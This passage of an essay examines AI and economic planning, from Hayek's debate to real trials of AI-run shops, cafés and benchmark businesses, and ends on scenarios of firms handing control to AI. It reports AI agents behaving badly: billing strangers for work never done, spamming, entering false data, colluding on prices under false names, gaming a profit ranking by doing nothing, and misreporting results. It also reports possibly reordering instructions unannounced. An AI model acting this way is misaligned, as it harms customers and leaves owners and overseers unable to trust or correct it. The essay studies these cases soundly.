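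They expect AI to undo it in two ways. First, AI can put local knowledge into a form headquarters can hold. It can read old records, learn experts' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking, and find patterns no person has noticed. Once the chain's software contains a record of what the neighbourhood eats, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the oven, and the original condition applies again.

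Second, AI lets headquarters process more information. If there are N shops and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition, for shops that are all alike, becomes

g > (N/K) × (1 + s(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 shops, with s still at 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters can follow only 10 shops, but by just over 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

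The model implies that managers who lose control of their shops have less reason to learn about their neighbourhoods, which is a problem for any plan to collect knowledge once and then run everything from the centre. A chain that copied everything its managers knew in January might find by December that nobody had learned anything since. It would then need AI to gather new knowledge on the spot, as well as to copy what people already know.

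### Evidence from retailing, and Goldfarb's reply

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that firms will get larger, a few firms will make more of an industry's sales, and local managers will have less autonomy. One of their examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose headquarters ran a computer system for its shops in the 1980s. The system gave managers instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasise and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

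Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff rather than store managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow, more in sales than in headcount.

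Almost all of this happened before capable AI, so it shows at most a correlation between easier access to information and central control. Other factors also contributed, including private-equity firms buying small businesses and combining them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave the question of whether adopting AI itself leads firms to centralise for future research.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could have the opposite effect. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the shops follow a manual. If AI makes tacit knowledge portable, a franchisee might no longer need the franchise. A restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a chain does. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task.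 He also expects AI to spread quickly, noting that 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that knowledge can also move outwards from headquarters, but they think the centre will still have the advantage where sites depend heavily on one another. Their disagreement with Goldfarb is largely about how much coordination requires common ownership. He points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which supply small sellers with payments and logistics while the sellers make their own business decisions. He seems more likely to be right about bakeries, which have little to coordinate beyond flour and deliveries, but an electricity grid is a better case for central control.

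Goldfarb also doubts that this model supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies, with good reason. The headquarters in the model belongs to one chain. The model shows when that chain should own its shops, but it doesn't follow that anyone should own all the chains.

### A simulated contest between a planner and two markets

Fernández Salguero uses simulations to compare ways of running a whole economy. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives demand figures with an error of about 3 per cent, works out the inputs that every sector needs, and gives essential sectors priority. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A "meta-market" adds smoother prices and more hedging against shortages. A separate scoring function then adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and corruption.

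| | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Mean loss in five test economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet in a simulated fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy, and an automated search found no conditions under which it would not. In the closest case, under the weighting least favourable to the planner, its loss was still about 4 per cent below the meta-market's.

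Fernández Salguero openly gives the reasons. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors in a representative economy without a firm, and no firm could move into them. The planner received the full table of inputs and capacities, plus an average of the local information that Hayek thought was so hard to centralise. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. In a separate test, exaggerating one's needs brought no advantage, but the test assumed that an auditor already had a good idea of the true needs.

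Innovation appears only as a penalty in the score, so neither the firms nor the planner can discover anything. Fernández Salguero also acknowledges that the simulation doesn't test polycentric planning, despite its title. Such planning would require many partly independent centres of decision, and the simulated regions don't make any decisions.

The simulation therefore supports the claim that the computing is manageable, but it has little bearing on the other two problems. Hayek objected in 1945 that giving all the knowledge to a single mind assumes the problem away, and his objection largely applies here.

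### What "Max" would have to observe and command

In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines an AI called Max that has unlimited computing power and the job of running the economy for human welfare, but still has to obtain the information it needs. People still choose what they buy, and human managers may still run firms.

Parson considers three versions. Quantity Max sends each firm its inputs and an output quota. Price Max sets every price and leaves firms to respond. Pigovian Max lets buyers and sellers agree on prices, then adds a tax or subsidy to each sale, so fossil fuels, for instance, would cost more and education less. It is named after Pigovian taxes, which charge people for harm they do to others.

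Parson rejects Quantity Max, even though its arithmetic is perfect, because managers could cut quality, skim off inputs or mistreat workers where it couldn't monitor them. Price Max reduces this problem by letting managers keep some of the profit from running a firm well. But Price Max still has to work out what a market would have revealed about resources, techniques and preferences.

Max would need readings from machines, firms' internal accounts, records of workers' skills and performance, and a detailed history of what people buy. To correct for pollution and similar harms, it would also need scientific data and some estimate of how much people mind those harms. Parson thinks the data about firms probably exist already, since large companies use them to direct their own operations. He is less confident about tacit knowledge. He assumes better sensors and well-designed disclosure rules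 could handle it, but admits others could contest this.

Max would also need considerable powers, because it would have to compel firms to disclose data and penalise them for falsifying it. Price Max would also have to suppress black markets, where people would trade at prices other than its own. Pigovian Max would need fewer powers because it takes its starting prices from real trades. It would still need information about every trade in order to adjust it, and traders who expect an adjustment may manipulate the starting price.

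Parson illustrates Hayek's fine-grained local conditions with day-old muffins sold at half price. Max could price those muffins separately only if it received information about which ones were a day old. Even after giving Max unlimited computing power, Parson finds the version that leaves markets in place and corrects them most promising.

### If AI could act everywhere at once

Hayek's planner is a distant board that receives reports. An AI planner could observe local conditions directly. Copies of one system could run every bakery, inspect every oven and talk to every customer, so Hayek's "man on the spot" would be part of the planner. A copy could act alone when there was no time to consult the others.

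This would solve much of the collecting problem, though perhaps not all of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig noted in 2025 that people were still better than AI at reading faces and at handling rare cases with little data. They expected these advantages to shrink, so resting the case against planning on them would be unwise.

The objection that managers misreport is more durable, because better technology doesn't remove their motive. A manager who wants an easy quota will understate what her ovens can do, and every figure that passes through someone with an interest in it is suspect. A planner with a copy of itself in each bakery avoids the problem by removing the manager. Parson points out that if each firm instead had a separate AI with its own interests, the bargaining would resume between AIs. So the planner's information improves as the people and systems around it lose their independence.

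The knowledge a planner needs may also not exist yet when the planner tries to collect it. Hayek wrote that only individuals know how important their various ends are to them. A stronger version of the argument is that they often don't know either until they have to choose. A customer might say on Monday that she would pay 6 for a fig loaf, then decide in the shop on Saturday not to buy it. On this view, she hadn't yet formed a preference on Monday, so no survey or sensor could have found it.

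A local AI could respond by offering her the loaf and seeing what she does. That would work, but the AI would be doing what a shop already does. This is partly why Parson lets people go on choosing what they consume. The objection is strong against a planner that chooses for people, but much weaker against one that plans production around their choices. Even then, whoever decides what to offer influences what people come to want. If an AI built Lange's television industry, the sales figures would partly measure demand that the AI had created.

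The discovery problem is clearest with new products, because nobody can observe the demand for something that nobody has tried to sell. This is how the miniature economy could get stuck making only chips. Parson suggests that Max could use favourable prices to encourage small experiments, and even do research itself. An AI with a copy in every bakery could try thousands of recipes in a week, far more than human bakers would.

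An AI planner might not try the right experiments, though. Bakers disagree about what is worth baking, and occasionally one with an unpromising idea turns out to be right. Copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake, so if the system judges fig bread hopeless, nobody bakes it. The planner could set money aside for ideas it expects to fail, but it would still be choosing which ones. Whether this drawback would outweigh the benefit of the extra experiments is an empirical question, and a simulation that leaves out discovery can't answer it.

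The last objection is specific to AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that machines may themselves increase the number of situations a plan has to cover. They call this a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. Suppose every family had an AI agent that rearranged its shopping whenever Max changed a price. Max would have to predict how millions of agents would react to its prices, while those agents were trying to predict Max. More computing power wouldn't necessarily help, because the agents could have more of it too.

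A single planner could avoid this by controlling or forbidding all other AI agents. As with misreporting, the planner would make the economy easier to learn about by reducing everyone else's freedom to act in it.

### One central planner or many AI-run firms

An AI that runs a single bakery faces a much smaller task than a central planner does. It can buy flour without tracking droughts, because the market price already reflects them. It needs to know about its own ovens and customers, and if it misjudges demand for fig bread, a competing bakery may still get it right. Little in Hayek's case for many separate planners depends on their being human. Separate AI systems could therefore come to set every production goal in an economy without anyone solving the central planner's problem.

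This makes Hayek's argument a poor defence of human decision-making. He wanted to leave decisions to the man on the spot because that man knew the local circumstances. If the AI in the bakery knows them better than the baker does, the same reasoning supports leaving decisions to the AI.

Mises's argument has a similar limit. He accepted that the state and municipal enterprises of his day could calculate, because they bought and sold in a surrounding market. AI-run firms could do the same, as long as there were enough independent traders for prices to be informative. If most firms ran copies of the same model, though, they might be only partly independent. Even with separate accounts and owners, they might all overlook the same product.

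Very large firms fall between competition and central planning. Hayek called the delegation of planning to organised industries, or monopoly, a halfway house that few people like when they see it. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right about firm size, AI could push an economy in that direction without anyone choosing central planning. A bakery chain that buys a flour mill can still check its internal flour price against what other bakeries pay, but a company that owns every mill and every bakery can't, because nobody else is buying flour. Its AI would have to work out what flour is worth without an outside price, so it would face the central planner's problem for that part of the economy.

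## What AI systems have decided in shops, factories and laboratories

A small shop is a good place to test whether an AI can set production goals, because the surrounding market already supplies the prices. Since 2025 the start-up Andon Labs has run such tests with vending machines, a gift shop and a café. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, expect AI-run businesses to arrive anyway. They are not trying to build a retail chain, but want to run the first such businesses themselves while monitoring every interaction.

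In these tests, people set the final goal of making money and left most decisions about how to reach it to the AI. Most of the businesses have lost money. The details are more useful than the totals, because some losses came from bad choices about what to sell and others from problems such as a delivery to a locked door.

### A fridge in an office

The best-documented test is Project Vend, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. An AI agent nicknamed Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who wrote to it on the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, though the agent wasn't told that they were the wholesaler.

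In the first phase, in early 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic found it fairly good at responding to what people wanted. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. When an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, other people wanted one too, and Claudius started a line of "specialty metal items". In the terms of the calculation debate, Claudius had discovered a demand that nobody knew about.

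Claudius then sold many of the cubes for less than they cost. It quoted prices without looking up what it would have to pay. One large purchase of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

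Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An owner who had read only the announcement would have wrongly thought the discounts had ended.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. By the next morning it was promising to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know why this happened. The first phase shows ways an AI shopkeeper can fail, but it is a poor guide to how often a current one would, because it used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old.

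### An AI boss for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also ask for payment before ordering anything. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

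Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. It had a tool for setting objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. In one message, Seymour Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter, required its own approval for all financial decisions, and banned prices with a margin below 50 per cent. In the same message, it put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, understating the gap by about $64.

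This is the clearest case so far of an AI setting derived targets for a business. People had set the final goal, one AI turned it into numerical targets, and another AI had to meet them. Anthropic hoped in particular that the new boss would stop Claudius from giving money away.

Under Cash, the chief executive, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds, which give up the whole price rather than part of it, tripled, and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

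A likely reason is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. Both had learned to be helpful to whoever was writing to them. When left alone overnight, they sometimes ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Approval from a second copy of the same system is a weak check because the copy can miss the same mistakes, just as a thousand copies of one AI planner might all judge fig bread hopeless.

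Anthropic got better results from fixed procedures. It now instructed Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. A third agent, which designed custom T-shirts and other merchandise, also did well, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of work helped. These changes affected how the work was done but did not change the choice of targets.

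The business improved. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and it expanded to New York and London. The cause is hard to identify, because Anthropic kept changing several things at once and its staff were also getting tired of haggling. For comparison, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human intervention.

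Claudius remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash supported the idea and worked out terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Neither agent had checked whether the deal was legal when another employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States.

Another incident bears more directly on control. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed a particular name. Claudius then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that another employee, Mihir, had won the job. The people running the experiment had to restore Cash. Because Claudius didn't check one customer's claim, it had in effect briefly given another customer the position that set the shop's targets.

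Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the system, and they found several ways to get free goods. The company said the agents still needed a lot of human help, both to stack shelves and to resolve their problems with customers.

### A shop on Union Street

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna was instructed to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and on Claude Fable 5 by July.

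People set the final goal, chose the premises and decided that the business would be a shop. Luna chose the production goals and most of the steps towards the final goal. Employees do the physical work, such as greeting customers and restocking shelves.

Luna's choice of stock has puzzled visitors. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, describes granola bars and honey next to books about mushrooms, and reports that an employee said Luna kept ordering candles in every size and scent. Luna once bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale in the shop. Mistakes in the staff timetable closed the store for several days.

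The shop's first dismissal was of an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its notes for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The case got a lot of attention in August, mostly as a story about a machine firing a person, which overstated Luna's role. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

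The newer model had the same weakness. In July another employee said they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna recorded this as no issue. The eagerness to please that cost Claudius money on tungsten seems to affect staff management too.

Luna's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 by September, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales were well below even the cost of running the AI. Five months' rent would come to $37,500, so if Luna's balance covers the rent, much of the decline comes from a site that people chose. New gift shops also often lose money, and there is no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

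Luna may run less of the shop than the publicity suggests. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room, because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a stray coaster and asked him to pick it up. Luna has much of the authority over what the shop buys, but the clerk, who can see the shop floor, has kept what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over it.

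### A café without cinnamon buns

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm also opened in April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona, which at that time used Google's Gemini model. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details alone (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

Mona handled the opening well. It arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn. It also found unusual sources of income. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months, and that the café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days.

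Mona did worse at the daily routine. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. According to Andon Labs' own account, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and then 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, and once placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours.

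Andon Labs blames some of this on the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an earlier order drops out of the window, Mona no longer has access to it. A paper order book would solve that problem, and better record-keeping software might too, so mistakes of this kind are weak evidence about whether an AI can judge what a café should serve.

Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit in June, when a screen on the wall showed that 18,486 kronor remained of the original 300,000 (about $28,000, though earlier reports had put the budget at $21,000). By then Andon Labs had switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how it managed. The barista found the new Mona more of a micromanager, which checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. The shop had no cinnamon buns on the day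 of the visit because Mona hadn't ordered any.

Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that over the summer Mona detected that staff were throwing away unsold pastries, and it stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. In November the only food on the counter was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left, some saying they wouldn't be back.

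Waste fell, but low waste is only a derived target, and Mona pursued it until it damaged the café's profits. This resembles the stock-reordering program that never receives data about customers who found an empty shelf. The café's records include discarded pastries but not the family that leaves hungry, although the barista saw them go. Mona had a telephone on the wall for customers' comments, but it apparently kept answering with the opening hours.

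*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports the latest figures. On most days the café made fewer than ten sales, and on many days the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. Switching to GPT-5.5 didn't make the café profitable, but the comparison with the previous model isn't fair, because GPT-5.5 took over when the account was almost empty and much of the novelty had worn off.

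During the June visit the reporter asked Mona, through the barista, what it wanted for the café. Mona answered that it wanted a warm neighbourhood place that still felt human, and that profit was like oxygen, necessary but not something to chase greedily. Its instructions had put a profitable café first, but this answer treats profit as a means of running a neighbourhood café. One reply is weak evidence of Mona's priorities, but if Mona had acted on it, the owners might have had some trouble telling whether it was following its instructions or had reordered them without saying so.

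### When the AI picks the business

Luna and Mona were assigned a shop and a café to run. At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs let AI models choose the type of business as well. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models each came up with five businesses, built the websites and sold to real customers. Each business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and the ability to create more agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages, required delivery within 24 hours and excluded anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

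All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked first despite selling nothing, because the models were ranked by profit. Andon Labs said Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. It spent little on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) also reports that Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data.

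Astra's answer solves the problem as posed. In the miniature economy of bread and chips, making nothing was the worst of the shape's four corners, but it becomes the best when every available business loses money. An agent that had truly done nothing would have lost no money and beaten all three. Still, an owner who hands over $1,000 and asks for a profit presumably wants somebody to try, though the instruction didn't say so.

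Claude was better at finding things that people would pay for. Its customers included builders who needed reports for energy permits and families who needed funeral programmes the same day. The funeral business made two sales worth $338 in total and still lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Faisal attributes Claude's losses to heavy advertising. The production goal seems reasonable, but Claude's way of pursuing it was expensive. Claude turned 1.7 per cent of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical human-run business.

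The test lasted only seventy-seven hours. Hardly any human founder would break even that quickly, and a business that pays for advertising up front should expect to lose money at first. The published losses also exclude the cost of running the models. The test therefore gives some evidence of how current models choose a business, but little of whether they could build one over a year.

Models given fewer rules behaved worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and sent them advertisements. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had never done. The company cancelled all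 the invoices. Several models were idle for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

Billing someone for nothing can also increase profit, at least until somebody complains. Andon Labs' rules excluded many such plans in advance, which may explain part of the difference between the two trials. Even under those rules, Gemini entered made-up birth dates on two sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one.

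### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, haggling with suppliers and paying daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and some deliveries arrive late. The score is the average over five runs. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year.

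A competitive version of the vending simulation puts several agents on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports August results in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This figure isn't comparable with the one from the version without competitors, because competitors take each other's customers.

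The agents in the simulation could email one another under false names, and they soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. If AI systems ran many real firms, such a cartel would make prices less reliable for each firm's planning. An advantage of simulation is that it can reveal this coordination, which a trial with a single café could not.

But a simulated year is easier than a real one. Programmers have to specify how customers behave, so the demand already exists and the agent only has to find it. A craze for tungsten cubes, for example, can happen only if a programmer thought of it. Physical problems are also mostly absent, because simulated deliveries always arrive, even if late. The real Mona arranged a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

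The simulation can also be repeated. Five runs of the same year show how much luck contributed, but the café has had one spring and one summer, and nobody can rerun them with a different model. A high score in the simulation is therefore good evidence that an agent can pursue a goal coherently for a long time, but weaker evidence that it would notice when the world had changed.

### A chemical plant and two laboratories

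For 35 days in early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a chemical plant's distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Conventional automatic controls couldn't manage the column well, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. The AI had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product up to standard while using as much waste heat as possible.

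It did this without a break, and the plant later adopted it permanently. The companies reported in 2023 that it had cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. People had decided what the plant made, how pure the product had to be and that saving heat was worthwhile. The AI ran the process, apparently better than the operators had.

Laboratories have automated somewhat higher-level decisions. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments, mixing ingredients and measuring the results. Over eight days it carried out 688 experiments in search of a better catalyst for producing hydrogen from water using light.

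A search program chose which mixtures to test. Ten ingredients and conditions could vary, giving far too many combinations to try them all. After each batch, the program estimated how well untested mixtures would perform and how uncertain each estimate was. It then picked a new batch that included some promising mixtures and some with very uncertain estimates. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

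The chemists set the production goal, which was to make hydrogen, and chose the ten ingredients and the measure of success. The program worked out how to meet that goal, but it could not add an ingredient or decide to make something else.

A later project shows what can go wrong when an automated laboratory also checks its own results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the system had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software proposed the recipes, robots carried them out, and software interpreted the X-ray measurements that show what a powder contains. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the products and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, in many cases because the software had mistaken known compounds for new ones. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as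 planned, and the weak point was the software's judgement that the products were what people had asked for.

### Which decisions AI has handled well

| Trial | Final goal | Production goals and targets | Route | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | People | AI, often at customers' request | Mostly AI | AI, with people restocking |
| Project Vend, phase two | People | AI chief executive and shopkeeper | AI, with people approving purchases | AI, with people restocking |
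| Andon Market | People | AI | AI, except the premises | AI and staff |
| Andon Café | People | AI, within a café | Mostly AI | AI and staff |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | People | AI, including the kind of business | AI, within set rules | Mostly AI |
| Chemical plant | People | People | People | AI |
| Robotic chemist | People | People | AI, within ten variables | Robot |

As the first column shows, no AI chose the final goal in any of these trials, so they don't test what would happen if one did. The record in the other three columns is mixed.

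AI has done well at one-off tasks such as finding a supplier, getting a permit or building a website, and very well at running a narrow physical process. It has done badly at running a shop day to day, largely because it loses track of what it has ordered or promised. Its choices of production goal have been better than the accounts suggest, since Claudius and Claude Fable 5.2 both found customers for products that nobody had told them to sell. Its interim targets have been worse. Seymour Cash cut discounts but let refunds grow, and Mona eliminated both the waste and the food.

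The quality of the feedback probably explains more about where AI has done well or badly than whether the decisions were low-level or high-level. A distillation column produces constant readings, and the robotic chemist could measure the hydrogen from each mixture, but the café's records contain nothing about customers who left without buying. If feedback is the main difference, better information could make AI much more capable of setting production goals without any improvement in the models. It would not help with goals that nobody measures, such as being liked by the café's neighbours.

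Most of these failures involved models that have since been replaced. The Project Vend business lost money in its first phase but usually didn't in its second, less than a year later, when it had newer models and better tools. The December test used current models, but for only 77 hours. The missing cinnamon buns are very weak evidence that AI will be unable to run a bakery in 2028.

Success on this scale wouldn't prove much either. When Mona orders 3,000 gloves, the price of gloves doesn't change, and the wholesaler loses nothing by delivering them. Anthropic has warned that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons, and that the effects could spread from one business to another. If one model ran ten thousand cafés and made the same mistake in all of them in the same week, demand for gloves would surge, and if AI systems also ran the glove factories, they might well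 hire more staff to meet it.

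## Why firms might let AI set their targets

The trials in shops and cafés give an owner little reason to hand over her production goals today. Many people who worry about AI and the economy expect owners to do it anyway, because their competitors will. The argument has four premises:

1. Advantage: AI makes a growing range of business decisions faster or more cheaply than people do, and about as well.
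2. Competition: a firm that delegates these decisions takes customers and investors from rivals that don't.
3. Checking: a firm whose staff check every decision loses most of what it gained by delegating.
4. Escalation: as AI improves, all of this becomes true of higher decisions too.

If the premises hold, the surviving firms will be the ones that let AI decide the most. A bakery might first let AI decide how to run the night shift, then which mill to buy from, and finally what to bake and for whom. This could happen even if every owner would prefer that no firm did it.

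### The ascended economy and the production web

Scott Alexander calls the end of this process an "ascended economy", one that has drifted so far from human control that it no longer has any relation to people. In his Slate Star Codex essay about the battery company that gradually replaces its people, he points out that each replacement is a good decision if the aim is profit. He says investment managers face the same pressure. Hedge fund managers get rich by keeping part of the money they handle, so an automated fund that took no cut would have an advantage even if it chose investments no better.

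Alexander mentions a real case in which two unsupervised bidding programs accidentally raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. A rule that a person must review any book price above $1,000 would presumably have prevented this at almost no cost. So the premise about checking can't be true of every decision, or at least not of every kind of check.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) fills in more of the steps. In his story, software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and settle some conflicts. Firms that don't rely heavily on it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate and close deals fastest, and those in materials, construction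 and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Critch calls this network the "production web". Eventually the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and the story ends in human extinction.

Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers do and once with banks that automate themselves to keep up with their customers, and the outcome is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. On this view, persuading one firm to keep its human managers achieves little, because another firm will take its place. In the version with the banks, governments face pressure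 too, because countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

These stories illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. One reader who greatly admired Critch's post objected that almost all the scenarios assume efficient markets, although large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

A firm can also delegate production to AI without losing sight of what the production is for. A firm whose AI works faithfully for its shareholders can automate, trade and invest about as fast as one whose AI values production for its own sake. Competition rewards firms for making money but has little effect on how their owners spend it. The four premises therefore support delegating production goals and derived targets much better than they support delegating final goals.

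The gap could still close in at least two ways. A firm that never pays its owners anything can reinvest all its profits, and might outgrow firms that do pay. Or a board might tell an obedient AI manager to stop consulting the board because meetings slow the company down. The AI would be following instructions, but the board would lose its main chance to notice that the AI had misunderstood what the board wanted.

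*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives another reason why firms might not reverse course: once AI-managed businesses set the pace, a firm needs more AI just to keep up. The systems start with emails and administration, and later run departments and supply chains that no person could manage. Meanwhile people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Owners in this account keep the right to take decisions back, but using it would do their firms too much damage.

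Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, which seems a fair account of how firms adopt most software. But they give no figures for how quickly dependence grows or how much it costs to undo. A bakery that has used an AI purchasing agent for a month could go back to telephoning the mill, but after ten years it might have no staff who know what to order.

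### When a review pays for itself

Whether a firm keeps checking its AI depends partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose a person's review of a decision costs $20 and 1 per cent of the AI's decisions are wrong. A review pays if

share of errors caught × error rate × cost of an error > price of a review

Here are three cases:

| Cost of an error | Errors that reviewers catch | Average saving per review | Does a $20 review pay? |
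|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | All | $50 | Yes |
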